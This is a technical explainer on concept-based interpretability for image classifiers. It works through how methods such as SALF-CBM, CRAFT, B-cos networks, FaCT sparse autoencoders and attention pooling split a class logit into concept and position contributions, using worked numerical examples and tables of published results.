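The residual is small, but the correction needs more attention. Each concept has its own correction, and for several concepts, including "sky", "wall" and "pool table", it reversed the sign of the contribution. The researchers note that many of these contributions were close to zero to begin with. But "train" also changed sign, and the absence of "train" is one of the four main reasons for the prediction. Several directions can share a name, so these may be different concepts. If they are the same, the correction determined the sign of one of the four main reasons. The maps leave out the correction, but the total printed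 with each map includes it, so the two may not match.

The detectors' names are less certain than the arithmetic. The researchers named each detector by comparing the area it marks with areas that people had labelled, and they accepted the best match if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. Of the 512 detectors in the scene network, 407 met this threshold, and they share 269 different names.

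### Building the concept maps into the classifier

A network that computes its logits from concepts has no reconstruction error. Benou and Riklin Raviv replace the head of a trained network with a 1×1 convolution that turns the feature grid into one map per concept. They train the convolution to match CLIP's red-circle scores for each location. They pool each map to a single number and train a linear layer to predict the class from these numbers. They call the result SALF-CBM, for "spatially-aware and label-free concept bottleneck model".

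Whether its logits are sums over positions depends on how it pools the maps. The paper says only that the maps are pooled "spatially", and the *Supplementary Materials for Show and Tell* don't name the operation either. If it's an average, each term is a fixed class weight times the concept's map value at a position, divided by N. If it's a maximum, only the strongest position for each concept contributes. Yan and colleagues' bottleneck model, by contrast, explicitly averages its maps, and Eisenberg and colleagues' model can also learn how much weight to give each region.

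Each published contribution score is the class weight times the concept's normalised activation, which is the pooled activation minus its mean over the training images, divided by its standard deviation. The scores and the bias add up exactly to the logit if and only if the linear layer receives the same normalised activations. Published scores need checking for this condition, which holds in Yan and colleagues' model.

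The heatmaps show activations, not contributions. The model displays the maps of the concepts with the largest absolute contributions, so a bright area may lower the class's logit.

Benou and Riklin Raviv compared their model with the original networks and with an earlier bottleneck model, which scores each concept once for the whole image. A sparse final layer uses only a few concepts or channels per class. These are the accuracies:

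| Model | Final layer | Birds | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original network | sparse | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| earlier bottleneck model | sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| SALF-CBM | sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| original network | full | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| SALF-CBM | full | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

The model does better than the original on scenes and ImageNet, and slightly worse on birds. For the full final layer, these results may reflect the number of concepts rather than an ability to reason through human concepts without losing accuracy. If the pooling is an average, the convolution, the pooling and the final layer are all linear, so together they amount to a single linear head on the original features. The ImageNet version computes 4,741 concepts from only 2,048 channels. That many directions will normally span the whole feature space,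 so the model could reproduce any ordinary linear head, even with random directions in place of concepts. The scenes version also has more concepts than channels. The bird version has 370 concepts for 512 channels, so it has to discard information, which is consistent with its slightly worse result.

The sparse results are better evidence for the concepts, because each class can use only a few of them. Sparsity also affects the explanation when there are more concepts than channels. The concept activations then depend on one another, and many sets of coefficients give identical logits on every image. The penalty that makes the final layer sparse determines which of these sets the reader gets as the explanation.

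Accuracy is weak evidence that the maps put concepts in the right places. The *Supplementary Materials for Show and Tell* report ImageNet accuracies between 74.17% and 75.32% for grids of 5 × 5, 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 and for three sizes of circle. They also describe two versions for vision transformers, one that computes the maps from the patch tokens alone and one that attaches the class token to every patch token. The second is slightly more accurate with a full final layer. But the class token is the same at every position, so it adds the same amount everywhere in a concept's map and gives no information about the concept's location.

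Errors in this model therefore appear as maps that don't match their names and as differences between the new classifier and the network it replaced, rather than as a residual. Explaining the new classifier's logits doesn't explain the original network's logits, even when both predict the same class.

The fixed weights make the model easy to correct. In one case, it classified a traffic light as a parking meter. Benou and Riklin Raviv found that the strongest concepts in the region around the lights were related to signs and had no weight for "traffic light". They raised the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" by 1 in that region, and the prediction became correct. With average pooling, one can calculate the effect of an edit in advance by multiplying its size by the share of the grid it covers and the concept's weight, after allowing for any normalisation.

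### Concepts that come with a ranking instead of a sum

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) also factorises a network's features but doesn't use the factors to break down a logit. It gathers images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops, and enlarges each crop to full image size. It then runs the crops through the network and averages each crop's feature grid into one vector. Non-negative matrix factorisation turns these vectors into a small set of concepts. The activations therefore describe crops, or whole images, instead of positions on a grid.

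To rank the concepts, the researchers use total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. The procedure varies the strengths of the concepts and measures how much of the variation in the network's output involves each one, alone or in combination with others. The indices are shares of variance, so they have no sign. If "beak" and "water" varied independently and by equal amounts, their coefficients of 2 and 1 would give them shares of 80% and 20%. In the example image, they contribute 2 points and 1 point. Changing the coefficient for "water" to −1 would leave its share at 20% but change its contribution to −1 point.

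The method does not express the logit as a sum of concept contributions, which lets it work at more layers. The class–concept coefficient exists only when everything after the features is linear. Fel and colleagues also want to use earlier layers, because concepts tend to merge towards the end of a network. When a concept is hard to interpret, they take the 10% of crops that activate it most and factorise the crops' features again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into parts. No fixed coefficient connects those parts to a logit. Gradients, the usual substitute, get noisier the further the layer is from the output, so Fel and colleagues prefer Sobol indices.

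The method also calculates the locations separately, tracing each concept's score back to the pixels with an attribution technique such as Grad-CAM. The resulting map shows which parts of the image activated the concept. In a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, each with its own map. This explains the mistake convincingly, since people often wear ski pants to clear snow. But neither the maps nor the ranking shows how many points of the "shovel" logit came from the dirt concept.

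*CRAFT* does not write the logit as a sum over concepts, but its factors could be used to do so at the last layer of a network with uniform pooling and a linear head. Each concept would contribute its activation times w_c · d_k, and the residual would come from the factorisation's error.

Factorisation also leaves concepts unnamed. Language-Anchored Decomposition (2026) names them without retraining the classifier. If the words only label finished factors, the activations, coefficients and residual stay the same, so a wrong word mislabels a contribution without changing its value. If the words also restrict which vectors the factorisation may use, the best possible fit to the features can only stay the same or get worse, and the error passes through the head into the residual.

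## What if the weights depend on the image?

A concept has a fixed coefficient only if every step after the concept layer is linear. The nonlinear head in the earlier example subtracts 1.5 from the pooled "beak" activation and replaces negative results with zero. Three images with activations of 1, 2 and 4 therefore get outputs of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. Dividing each output by its activation gives 0, 0.25 and 0.625, so no single coefficient fits all three images. When the concepts come from the middle of a network, many nonlinear layers may follow, and one concept can change the effect of another.

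One solution is to let the weights change with the image, but then many different sets of weights give the correct logit for any one image. Suppose the activations in the waterbird example, 4 for "beak" and 2 at each water position, produce a logit of 2.5. A weight of 0.625 for the beak and zero for the water gives the right total, but so does a weight of zero for the beak and 0.625 at each water position. Fixed weights have to fit every image at once, which rules out most such choices. When the weights can vary by image, requiring the contributions to add up to the logit rules out very little, so there has to be another reason for choosing one set.

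In a dynamic-linear network, that reason comes from the computation itself. The output equals a matrix times the input,

f(x) = W(x) × x

and the layers determine W(x) as they process the image.

### ReLU networks without biases

ReLU, a very common nonlinear step, multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by 0. Once an image has passed through the network, the pattern of ones and zeros is known, so each layer acts as an ordinary matrix, and W(x) is the product of these matrices. A slightly different image usually gives the same pattern, so W(x) is also the gradient of the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that the gradient times the input equals the output exactly if the network has no biases. The proof uses the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output.

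This identity fails when the network has biases. The nonlinear head has a bias of −1.5. When the activation is 4, the slope is 1, so slope times activation is 4, but the bias lowers the output to 2.5. When the activation is 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the bias contributes nothing. A bias inside the network therefore contributes an amount that depends on the image, unlike the bias of a linear head, which adds the same amount to a class's logit for every image.

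Srinivas and Fleuret restore the total by adding each bias multiplied by the gradient of the logit with respect to that bias. They also count implicit biases, such as the running averages that batch normalisation subtracts from each channel. They found that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks. These terms make the decomposition exact, but they assign part of the logit to the network's parameters instead of to anything in the image.

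It's simpler to train without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three ImageNet classifiers this way in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. The share of images with the correct class among the top five predictions fell from 92.56% to 91.12% for a ResNet-50, and by less than a percentage point for the older AlexNet and VGG16. These networks also handle contrast differently. Multiplying the input by 0.3 multiplies every logit by 0.3, so the predicted class stays the same. A drawback is that an all-zero input always gives every class a logit of zero.

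An exact W(x) can still be uninterpretable. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) makes this point about piecewise-linear networks, which include ReLU networks. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) adds that a ReLU network's weights for a given input don't generally line up with the patterns in that input. A map of those weights can therefore add up to the logit without resembling anything in the photograph.

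### The B-cos transform

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit of the network to make the weights easier to read. An ordinary neuron computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x. Their unit scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

**B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)**

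The designer chooses the number B. With B = 1, the second factor disappears and the unit is linear. If B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), then the dot product is 3, the length of x is 5, and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The input (5, 0), which is equally long but points along the weights, gives an output of 5.

The output can't exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when weights and input point the same way. Training rewards a large logit for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class. A larger B strengthens this pressure. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the explanations located objects much better.

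#### Why a stack of layers becomes one matrix

A B-cos layer contains many such units, and each unit's weights form one row of a matrix Ŵ. For an input a, multiplying each row by its own cosine factor gives a new matrix W̃(a), and the layer's output is W̃(a) × a. In the example, the row (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0), and (0.6, 0) · (3, 4) is 1.8.

The next layer does the same with the output of the first. Writing a₂ for that output, two layers compute

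W̃₂(a₂) × a₂ = W̃₂(a₂) × W̃₁(x) × x

and L layers compute

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) × … × W̃₂(a₂) × W̃₁(x) × x = W(x) × x

Every matrix in the product depends on the image, but all of them are fixed once the image is given. They can then be multiplied without any approximation into a single matrix with a row for each class. The same algebra works from any intermediate layer to the logits, which makes it useful for finding the contributions of concepts.

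#### What the matrix leaves out

W(x) isn't the gradient in a B-cos network, because the cosine factors also change when the input changes. In the example, the two inputs contribute 1.8 and 0, but changing the second input from 4 to 0 would raise the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input vector would then line up with the weights. Multiplying the inputs by the true gradient gives about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. Both decompositions are exact, but only the one based on the gradient gives the second input a nonzero contribution.

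*SIC* (2025) argues that B-cos explanations satisfy sensitivity, a standard requirement that an input have a non-zero attribution if changing it alone changes the prediction. The argument treats the matrix as fixed while explaining an image, though *SIC* acknowledges that the matrix varies between images. If the matrix isn't held fixed, the example is a counterexample, because the second input contributes zero both before and after the change. *SIC* also describes B-cos networks as piecewise linear, which would keep the matrix constant for small enough changes, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues correctly note that B-cos transforms are dynamic-linear, not piecewise linear. The terms therefore show how the network combined its inputs for one image with the weights it used there, but not how those weights came about.

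### Normalisation, attention and hidden biases

The 2022 networks had no batch normalisation. In the 2023 work, Böhle and colleagues brought normalisation back by treating division by the standard deviation as one more factor that depends on the image. They removed the learned offsets and, in layers that subtract averages stored during training, that subtraction too.

In small B-cos networks trained on CIFAR-10 with biases left in, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits when the networks used batch normalisation. They contributed little with layer normalisation, which computes its averages from the current image. An explanation that ignores biases can therefore miss most of the reason one class scored higher than another, depending on the network's design.

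Self-attention needs little change. It computes a table of weights from the tokens and uses it to mix them, so its output is its input multiplied by a matrix that depends on the image. Transformers also add a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and these vectors act as biases. The pixel contributions in a B-cos vision transformer therefore don't quite add up to the logit. A sum over concepts from a later layer avoids this problem because the network has already added the vectors by then.

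All these networks still add one constant, log(1/(C − 1)), to each logit before converting it to a probability, where C is the number of classes. The constant is about −6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and it can't affect their ranking because it is the same for every class. The conversion treats each class separately, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one, as they do in most classifiers.

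Some networks learned a substitute for the missing biases. In a ResNet-18, Böhle and colleagues found that the borders of the image added a large positive amount to the logit of every class. The network then seemed to use the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The maps were correct, but they highlighted the borders of every photograph. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object stand out again, as did changing the training targets so that wrong classes no longer needed strongly negative logits. Contributions that sum exactly to one class's logit can therefore consist largely of terms that every class shares.

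### Are B-cos networks accurate and readable?

With a standard training schedule on ImageNet, 11 B-cos convolutional networks scored between 0.2 and 2.0 percentage points below their ordinary versions. Böhle and colleagues also trained the ordinary networks without biases, and nine of the 11 then did worse than their B-cos counterparts. By their figures, removing the biases lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by about 2.6 points and that of a ResNet-101 by about 7.3. These losses are larger than those Hesse and colleagues found, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Hesse and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five.

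The losses were larger with newer designs. A small ConvNeXt lost 5.0 points under a longer training schedule, and the smallest vision transformer lost 10.3, but large vision transformers lost less than one point.

*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing convolutional networks and vision transformers into B-cos networks. The converted networks were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate, and they needed only a fraction of the training. However, the explanation applies to the converted network, whose weights differ from the original's.

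To test the pixel maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid. For each class, they measured what share of the positive contribution fell on that class's photograph. An even spread would score 11%. For a B-cos ResNet-50, the network's own contributions scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

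The grids consist of images that the networks classified confidently and correctly, so the scores may be lower for harder images. But the gap between two methods on the same network is still informative. Both methods are designed to account for the output, so the gap comes from how they distribute it.

### How FaCT derives its sum

A B-cos network by itself explains a logit in terms of pixels. FaCT, the model that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built, inserts a sparse autoencoder between two of the network's layers, so that everything the later layers receive has passed through a list of concepts. The derivation has six steps:

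1. The layers up to the chosen point turn the image into a feature grid. Write F(i,j) for the feature vector in row i and column j.
2. At every position separately, the autoencoder multiplies this vector by a matrix and applies ReLU. It keeps only the largest few results and sets the rest to zero. The outcome is U(i,j,k), the activation of concept k at that position.
3. The autoencoder rebuilds the feature vector from the activations. Each concept has a dictionary vector v_k, and the rebuilt vector is F̆(i,j) = Σ over k of U(i,j,k) × v_k.
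4. The remaining layers receive F̆ instead of F and compute the logits from it.
5. Those layers are dynamic-linear, so the logit of class c is Σ over i and j of w̃_c(i,j) · F̆(i,j). The vector w̃_c(i,j) is the part of the class's row of the matrix that applies to that position.
6. Replacing F̆ with the expression in step 3 gives the sum over concepts and positions:

**logit_c = Σ over k Σ over i,j of W(U)(i,j,k) × U(i,j,k)**

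Here W(U)(i,j,k) = w̃_c(i,j) · v_k. This has the same form as the class–concept coefficient for a linear head, w_c · d_k, but the class's weight vector now varies with position and image and includes the factor 1/N from average pooling. Summing one concept's terms over all positions gives that concept's contribution to the class.

The autoencoder can't have biases, or part of the logit would again belong to no concept. The algebra still works if the autoencoder keeps only the largest activations, because for a given image this multiplies each activation by 1 or 0, as ReLU does.

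The sum has no residual, even though the autoencoder reconstructs the features imperfectly. The reconstruction error changes the logit itself, so FaCT can give a different logit from the B-cos network it was built on.

Bias-free ReLU layers after the autoencoder would give an equally exact sum, so steps 1 to 6 don't require B-cos layers in particular. The case for B-cos layers is stronger before the autoencoder, where they make it possible to trace a concept back to pixels and get a readable picture.

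#### Weights in the running example

Now suppose that several such layers follow the concepts in the waterbird example, and that for this image they give "beak" a weight of 0.5 and the two water positions weights of 0.5 and −0.25:

| Position | Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | beak | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| bottom left | water | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| bottom right | water | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

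The logit is 2.5, with no bias to add. Under uniform pooling, each water position had a weight of 0.25 and contributed 0.5. Here the water at the bottom left supports "waterbird", and the same amount at the bottom right counts against it. The later layers might have recognised a pond on one side and a wet road on the other. The sum shows that they treated the two positions differently, but not why, because the weight compresses everything those layers did into one number.

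Dynamic weights can show that a concept's effect depends on its surroundings, which fixed coefficients can't. But with dynamic weights, a single table of classes and concepts no longer covers every image. Any average weight reported for "water" would need a description of the images it covers, and could hide changes in sign between them.

Opposite signs for one concept within an image require at least one layer that does more than classify and average. Suppose only a B-cos classifier and average pooling follow the autoencoder. If the network classifies each position before averaging, the weight for class c is

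(1/N) × |cos(F̆(i,j), ŵ_c)|^(B−1) × (ŵ_c · v_k)

Only the cosine factor depends on the position, and it can't be negative. The weight's sign comes from ŵ_c · v_k, which is the same at every position and for every image. If the network averages over positions before classifying, the size of the weight is also the same at every position. Böhle and colleagues note that, unlike a linear head, a B-cos classifier gives different logits depending on whether the network averages before or after classifying. In their CIFAR-10 ResNets, they classified first.

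The example therefore applies to a concept layer earlier in the network. For concepts from the last block of a convolutional network, FaCT's weights should be much closer to fixed coefficients.

In FaCT, unlike in Doumanoglou and colleagues' method, a concept with zero activation always contributes zero. It can affect the logit only by changing the weights of the concepts that are present, and the list of contributions doesn't show this effect.

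### Activation maps and contribution maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also trace concepts back to the image. Each activation is a dynamic-linear function of the features before it, and those features are a dynamic-linear function of the pixels. A concept's total activation therefore splits into one contribution per pixel, which gives a much finer map than a 7 × 7 grid enlarged to the size of the photograph.

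The appendix to their paper describes two ways to do this. One starts from the concept's summed activation, Σ over i,j of U(i,j,k), which counts every position equally. The other starts from its contribution to a class, Σ over i,j of W(U)(i,j,k) × U(i,j,k), which gives each position its own signed weight. For "water" in the example, the summed activation is 4 and the contribution is 0.5. A map of the summed activation would show both bottom corners equally strongly, while a map of the contribution would show the left corner as positive and the right corner as negative.

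In their experiments, the researchers "did not find distinguishable difference" between the two kinds of map, so they drew activations throughout the paper. They don't give a measurement of how similar the maps were, or an explanation. Several things could produce this result:

- **Sparse activations.** If a concept is active at only one position, weighting that position changes the brightness of the whole map but not its pattern.
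- **Similar weights.** The weights may vary little across the positions where a concept is active. This is especially plausible in the last block, where they can't change sign if only a classifier and pooling follow.
- **The way the maps are drawn.** Böhle and colleagues' standard B-cos pictures show only pixels with positive contributions and rescale the brightness for each image. If FaCT's pictures follow the same recipe, they would hide negative regions and differences in overall strength.
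- **The choice of images.** The paper illustrates each concept with the images that activate it most. Weights may vary more in images where the concept is weaker or appears in an unusual setting.

One could distinguish between these explanations by correlating the two maps for each concept and counting how often the weights change sign among its active positions. Until someone does this, FaCT's activation maps are good evidence of what a concept responds to, but weaker evidence of where that concept raised a particular class's logit.

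The pixel maps may help people understand the concepts. In a study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale, with different groups seeing each concept with and without its maps. For concepts from an early layer, the average rating was about half a point higher with the maps. But the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of those will have scored low by chance, and their ratings would tend to rise with a new group of people even if the maps were useless. The study gives more convincing evidence about the concepts themselves, which the volunteers rated as much more interpretable than the individual channels of a B-cos network.

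### Training, accuracy and speed

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used pretrained B-cos versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a small vision transformer. They kept these networks fixed and trained the autoencoders on feature vectors from ImageNet's training images for 16 passes through the data. Positions that contributed more to the original network's prediction were more likely to enter the training set, so each autoencoder was trained most on the features that the network used.

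They tried several dictionary sizes and limits on the number of active concepts, and chose these:

| Network | Layer | Concepts | Most active at one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | last of four blocks | 16,384 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | third block | 16,384 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | second block | 8,192 | 32 |
| vision transformer | last of ten layers | 8,192 | 32 |
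| vision transformer | ninth layer | 16,384 | 32 |
| vision transformer | eighth layer | 8,192 | 32 |
| vision transformer | fourth layer | 16,384 | 64 |

On a 7 × 7 grid, a dictionary of 16,384 concepts gives about 800,000 possible terms per class. If at most 16 concepts are active at each position, no more than 784 of these terms can be non-zero. That is still a lot to read, but fewer concepts account for most of the positive contribution to any one logit. Earlier layers need more active concepts per image to reach the same accuracy.

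The autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every configuration in the main comparison. That drop is relative to the B-cos network, which is itself less accurate than a conventional network. For ResNet-50, the difference between those two networks was 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the training schedule. On photographs of 200 bird species, adding the autoencoder to a ResNet-34 lowered accuracy by less than 1 point at the two later layers.

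In return, the concepts are more consistent than the network's own channels. The researchers measured this by using features from DINOv2, a separate vision network, to compare the parts of different images that each concept or channel highlights. In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average and the channels 0.09, where a random concept would score zero. This supports the claim that a concept picks out similar things across images, at least as DINOv2 represents them, but it doesn't test the weights.

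The autoencoder adds little to the running time. A B-cos DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images, and the FaCT versions took between 108 and 112 seconds, or less than 0.2 milliseconds more per image. These times cover prediction but not computing the contributions, which takes an extra backward pass through the later layers for each class of interest.

Retraining the autoencoder with a different limit on active concepts gives a partly different dictionary. For two layers of DenseNet-121, the dictionaries had average stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70, where identical dictionaries would score 1.

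In a deletion test, removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of other importance measures.

### Tracing concepts through the layers

With autoencoders at two layers of a dynamic-linear network, the same derivation can split the activation of a concept at the later layer into contributions from concepts at the earlier layer. The later concept's activation takes the place of the logit, and the layers between the two autoencoders supply the weights.

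In Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' example of a school bus, a late concept for wheels contributes to the "school bus" logit, and an early concept for curves supplies 2.9% of the activation of "wheel". We can also skip the intermediate layer and split the logit directly into early concepts, in which case the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of it. The shares of wheels and yellow can't be added together, because both splits divide the same logit and the late "wheel" concept already includes whatever the early concepts supplied to it.

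The percentages also depend on the denominator. When comparing the "basketball" and "volleyball" logits of a misclassified photograph, the researchers divided each concept's contribution by the sum of the positive contributions. A concept can therefore account for a large percentage of the positive contributions to a class even if negative contributions cancel most of them and leave the logit small.

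A chain through two layers requires both autoencoders in the network, and the second reconstructs features that already contain the first one's errors. Accuracy figures for a single autoencoder don't show how well such a network classifies. The sum at each stage is exact for the network with both autoencoders, but matching the original network more closely would require more accurate reconstruction at both layers.

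## How do attention and other pooling rules weight positions, and what changes?

Average pooling gives a position the same weight in every photograph. Other pooling rules let the weights depend on the image, and with a linear head most of them still produce a logit of the form

logit_c = bias_c + Σ over p of weight(p) × s_c(p)

where s_c(p) is the local score w_c · h(p). The choice of rule can change the prediction. The table applies four rules to the running example without changing the activations or the class weights. The two concept columns show contributions to the "waterbird" logit.

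| Pooling rule | Weights on the positions | "beak" | "water" | "waterbird" logit | "landbird" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | 0.25 each | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| attention | 0.7 top left, 0.1 elsewhere | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| maximum of each concept | 1 where the concept is strongest | 8 | 2 | 10.5 | 8 |
| maximum of each class's local score | 1 top left | 8 | 0 | 8.5 | 10 |

The beak still favours "landbird" and the water still favours "waterbird", so the prediction depends on how much weight the water gets. The two water positions get half of the total weight with average pooling. With attention they get only a fifth, and "landbird" is ahead by 0.1.

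A network trained with a different pooling rule would also learn different features and class weights. Karjauv therefore advises choosing a rule to fix a particular failure instead of treating the rules as interchangeable.

### Max pooling and log-sum-exp

Max pooling per concept keeps only each concept's strongest position. Prototype networks, which compare every position with a set of learned typical patches, usually do this by counting just the best match for each patch. The sum has only one term per concept and doesn't depend on the object's size. A beak that fills two positions still contributes 8, whereas average pooling would double its contribution.

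One drawback of max pooling is that a puddle counts as much as a lake if their strongest activations are equal. Another is that the rule doesn't determine which position gets credit when there is a tie, as there is for the 2 points from "water", which is equally active at both bottom positions. Max pooling can also be hard to train because gradients can vanish, as Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) warn in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*.

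Log-sum-exp is a softer version of the maximum:

pooled score = τ × log Σ over p of exp(s(p) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how soft it is. Near zero, the result is almost exactly the highest local score. At any temperature, raising the score at position p raises the pooled score at the rate

π(p) = exp(s(p) / τ) / Σ over q of exp(s(q) / τ)

These rates sum to one, so they can serve as position weights. Each class has its own local scores and therefore its own set of weights. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) use the rates this way in *Concepts in Motion*, a concept bottleneck model for video in which short time windows replace positions. They multiply each concept's activation by its class weight and by π, then sum the products over time.

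With log-sum-exp pooling, the concept contributions don't add up to the logit, even with the bias included. The pooled score equals the weighted sum of the position scores, Σ π(p) × s(p), plus τ times the entropy of the weights, which grows as the weights become more even. In the running example with τ = 4, the weights for "waterbird" are 0.63, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.14. "Beak" contributes 5.06, "water" contributes 0.56, and the bias adds 0.5, but the logit is 10.33. The remaining 4.21 points come from the entropy term and don't belong to any concept. Lowering the temperature τ shrinks this term but also moves the rule closer to a plain maximum.

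Knab and colleagues' best standard model reached 87.5% accuracy on cooking videos, compared with 75.8% for a model that averages the same features over time. On UCF101, a collection of shorter clips, the figures were 98.0% and 97.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule, because their model also processes each concept's activations over time before pooling.

Benou and Riklin Raviv's bottleneck model may also pool with a softmax, though their paper doesn't specify the pooling rule. Eisenberg and colleagues built their own version of the model for comparison and used what they call its "softmax spatial pooling". If the original also uses a softmax, its position weights change from image to image, and its terms don't contain the fixed factor 1/N.

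### Learned weights

Log-sum-exp derives a position's weight from its score. Attention pooling computes the weight separately, so a position can have a high weight and a low score. Ilse and colleagues designed their version for multiple-instance learning, in which one label covers a whole bag of items, such as the tiles of a pathology slide with a single diagnosis. A small network computes the weights:

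a(p) = exp(u · tanh(U × h(p))) / Σ over q of exp(u · tanh(U × h(q)))

Training sets the matrix U and the vector u. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, a gated version multiplies its output by a second learned factor between 0 and 1.

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so the pooled score always lies between the lowest and highest local scores. Attention can still keep a large background from outweighing a small object. In the earlier 7 × 7 example, averaging gave each position a weight of 2.0%, and 48 weak positions outweighed a strong one. The strong position outweighs the other 48 once its weight exceeds 2.4%.

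### What attention adds to the average

An identity from statistics separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the scores:

**Σ over p of w(p) × s(p) = N × (mean of w × mean of s + covariance of w and s)**

The covariance is the average, over all positions, of how far w lies from its mean times how far s lies from its mean. It is positive if high weights tend to coincide with high scores. Since attention weights sum to one, their mean is 1/N, and the identity becomes

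pooled score = mean of s + N × covariance of w and s

The mean of s is exactly what average pooling would give. Average pooling has no covariance term because its weights never vary. In the running example:

| Part of the "waterbird" logit | Mean of local scores | N × covariance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beak" | 2 | +3.6 | 5.6 |
| "water" | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| bias | – | – | 0.5 |

Attention has raised the contribution of "beak" by 3.6 points and lowered that of "water" by 0.6, although the photograph contains the same amount of each as before. A large contribution can therefore mean that a concept is plentiful or that the positions containing it have high weights, and the covariance term shows how much is due to the weights. The covariance terms add a total of 5.1 to the "landbird" logit and 3.0 to the "waterbird" logit, which changes the prediction.

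Some models compute separate attention weights for each class, so each class has its own covariance term and two classes can get different logits from identical local scores. If both classes have local scores of 8, 0, 2 and 2, a class with the attention weights from the example gets 6 points, while a class with equal weights gets 3. Comparing local scores shows which class a position contributes to most when all classes share one set of weights, but with separate weights the comparison has to use the weighted scores.

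### Why an attention weight isn't a contribution

With a linear head, a position's contribution is its attention weight times its local score. A heatmap of attention weights therefore shows only one of the two factors, though people often read it as an explanation. In the example, the three positions without a beak all have a weight of 0.1, so the heatmap shows them in the same colour. But the empty one contributes nothing to either class, while each water position adds 0.2 to "waterbird" and subtracts 0.2 from "landbird".

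*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that assigned a slide of a kidney tumour to the wrong subtype. The attention map highlighted tissue from the adrenal gland but did not show whether that tissue counted for or against each of three subtypes. Separate contribution maps for each class showed that the model had counted the gland as evidence for the wrong subtype, while correctly counting tumour tissue elsewhere as evidence for the right one.

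A nonlinear classifier after the pooling is a deeper problem because it breaks the exact sum, as it does with average pooling. Ilse and colleagues allow such a classifier and call the attention weights only a "proxy" for scores of individual items. Suppose a slide has two tiles, each with a tumour activation of 2 and an attention weight of 0.5, and the classifier is the earlier nonlinear head, which subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero. The pooled activation is 2, so the output is 0.5. Either tile alone would supply 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5, so the output depends on having both. One could credit each tile with 0.25 points, but that split would be a convention rather than something the network computed.

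#### Scoring before summing

Javed and colleagues change the order of the operations. Writing ψ for the classifier, which is a small neural network, the two models are

ordinary: logits = ψ(Σ over p of a(p) × h(p))

additive: logits = Σ over p of ψ(a(p) × h(p))

The additive model gives every tile a score for each class, positive or negative, and these scores add up exactly to the logits. In exchange, it can't represent combinations of tiles that matter only together, like the pair in the example, unless earlier layers or the attention weights capture them. The researchers looked for a loss of accuracy on three collections of pathology slides:

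| Pooling | Breast cancer metastases | Lung cancer subtypes | Kidney cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 75.1% | 83.0% | 91.8% |
| average, additive | 73.4% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| attention | 77.3% | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| attention, additive | 83.0% | 88.6% | 91.5% |

With attention, the additive version did at least as well on all three tasks. The largest improvement, on metastases, was about seven of the 129 test slides, and the researchers report no error bars. The results are therefore better evidence that the additive version does no serious harm to performance than that it improves it. Attention did not always help, since plain averaging did better on kidney cancer.

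The contribution maps also matched a pathologist's markings of cancer more closely than the same model's attention maps did. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, was 0.42 for contributions and 0.36 for attention.

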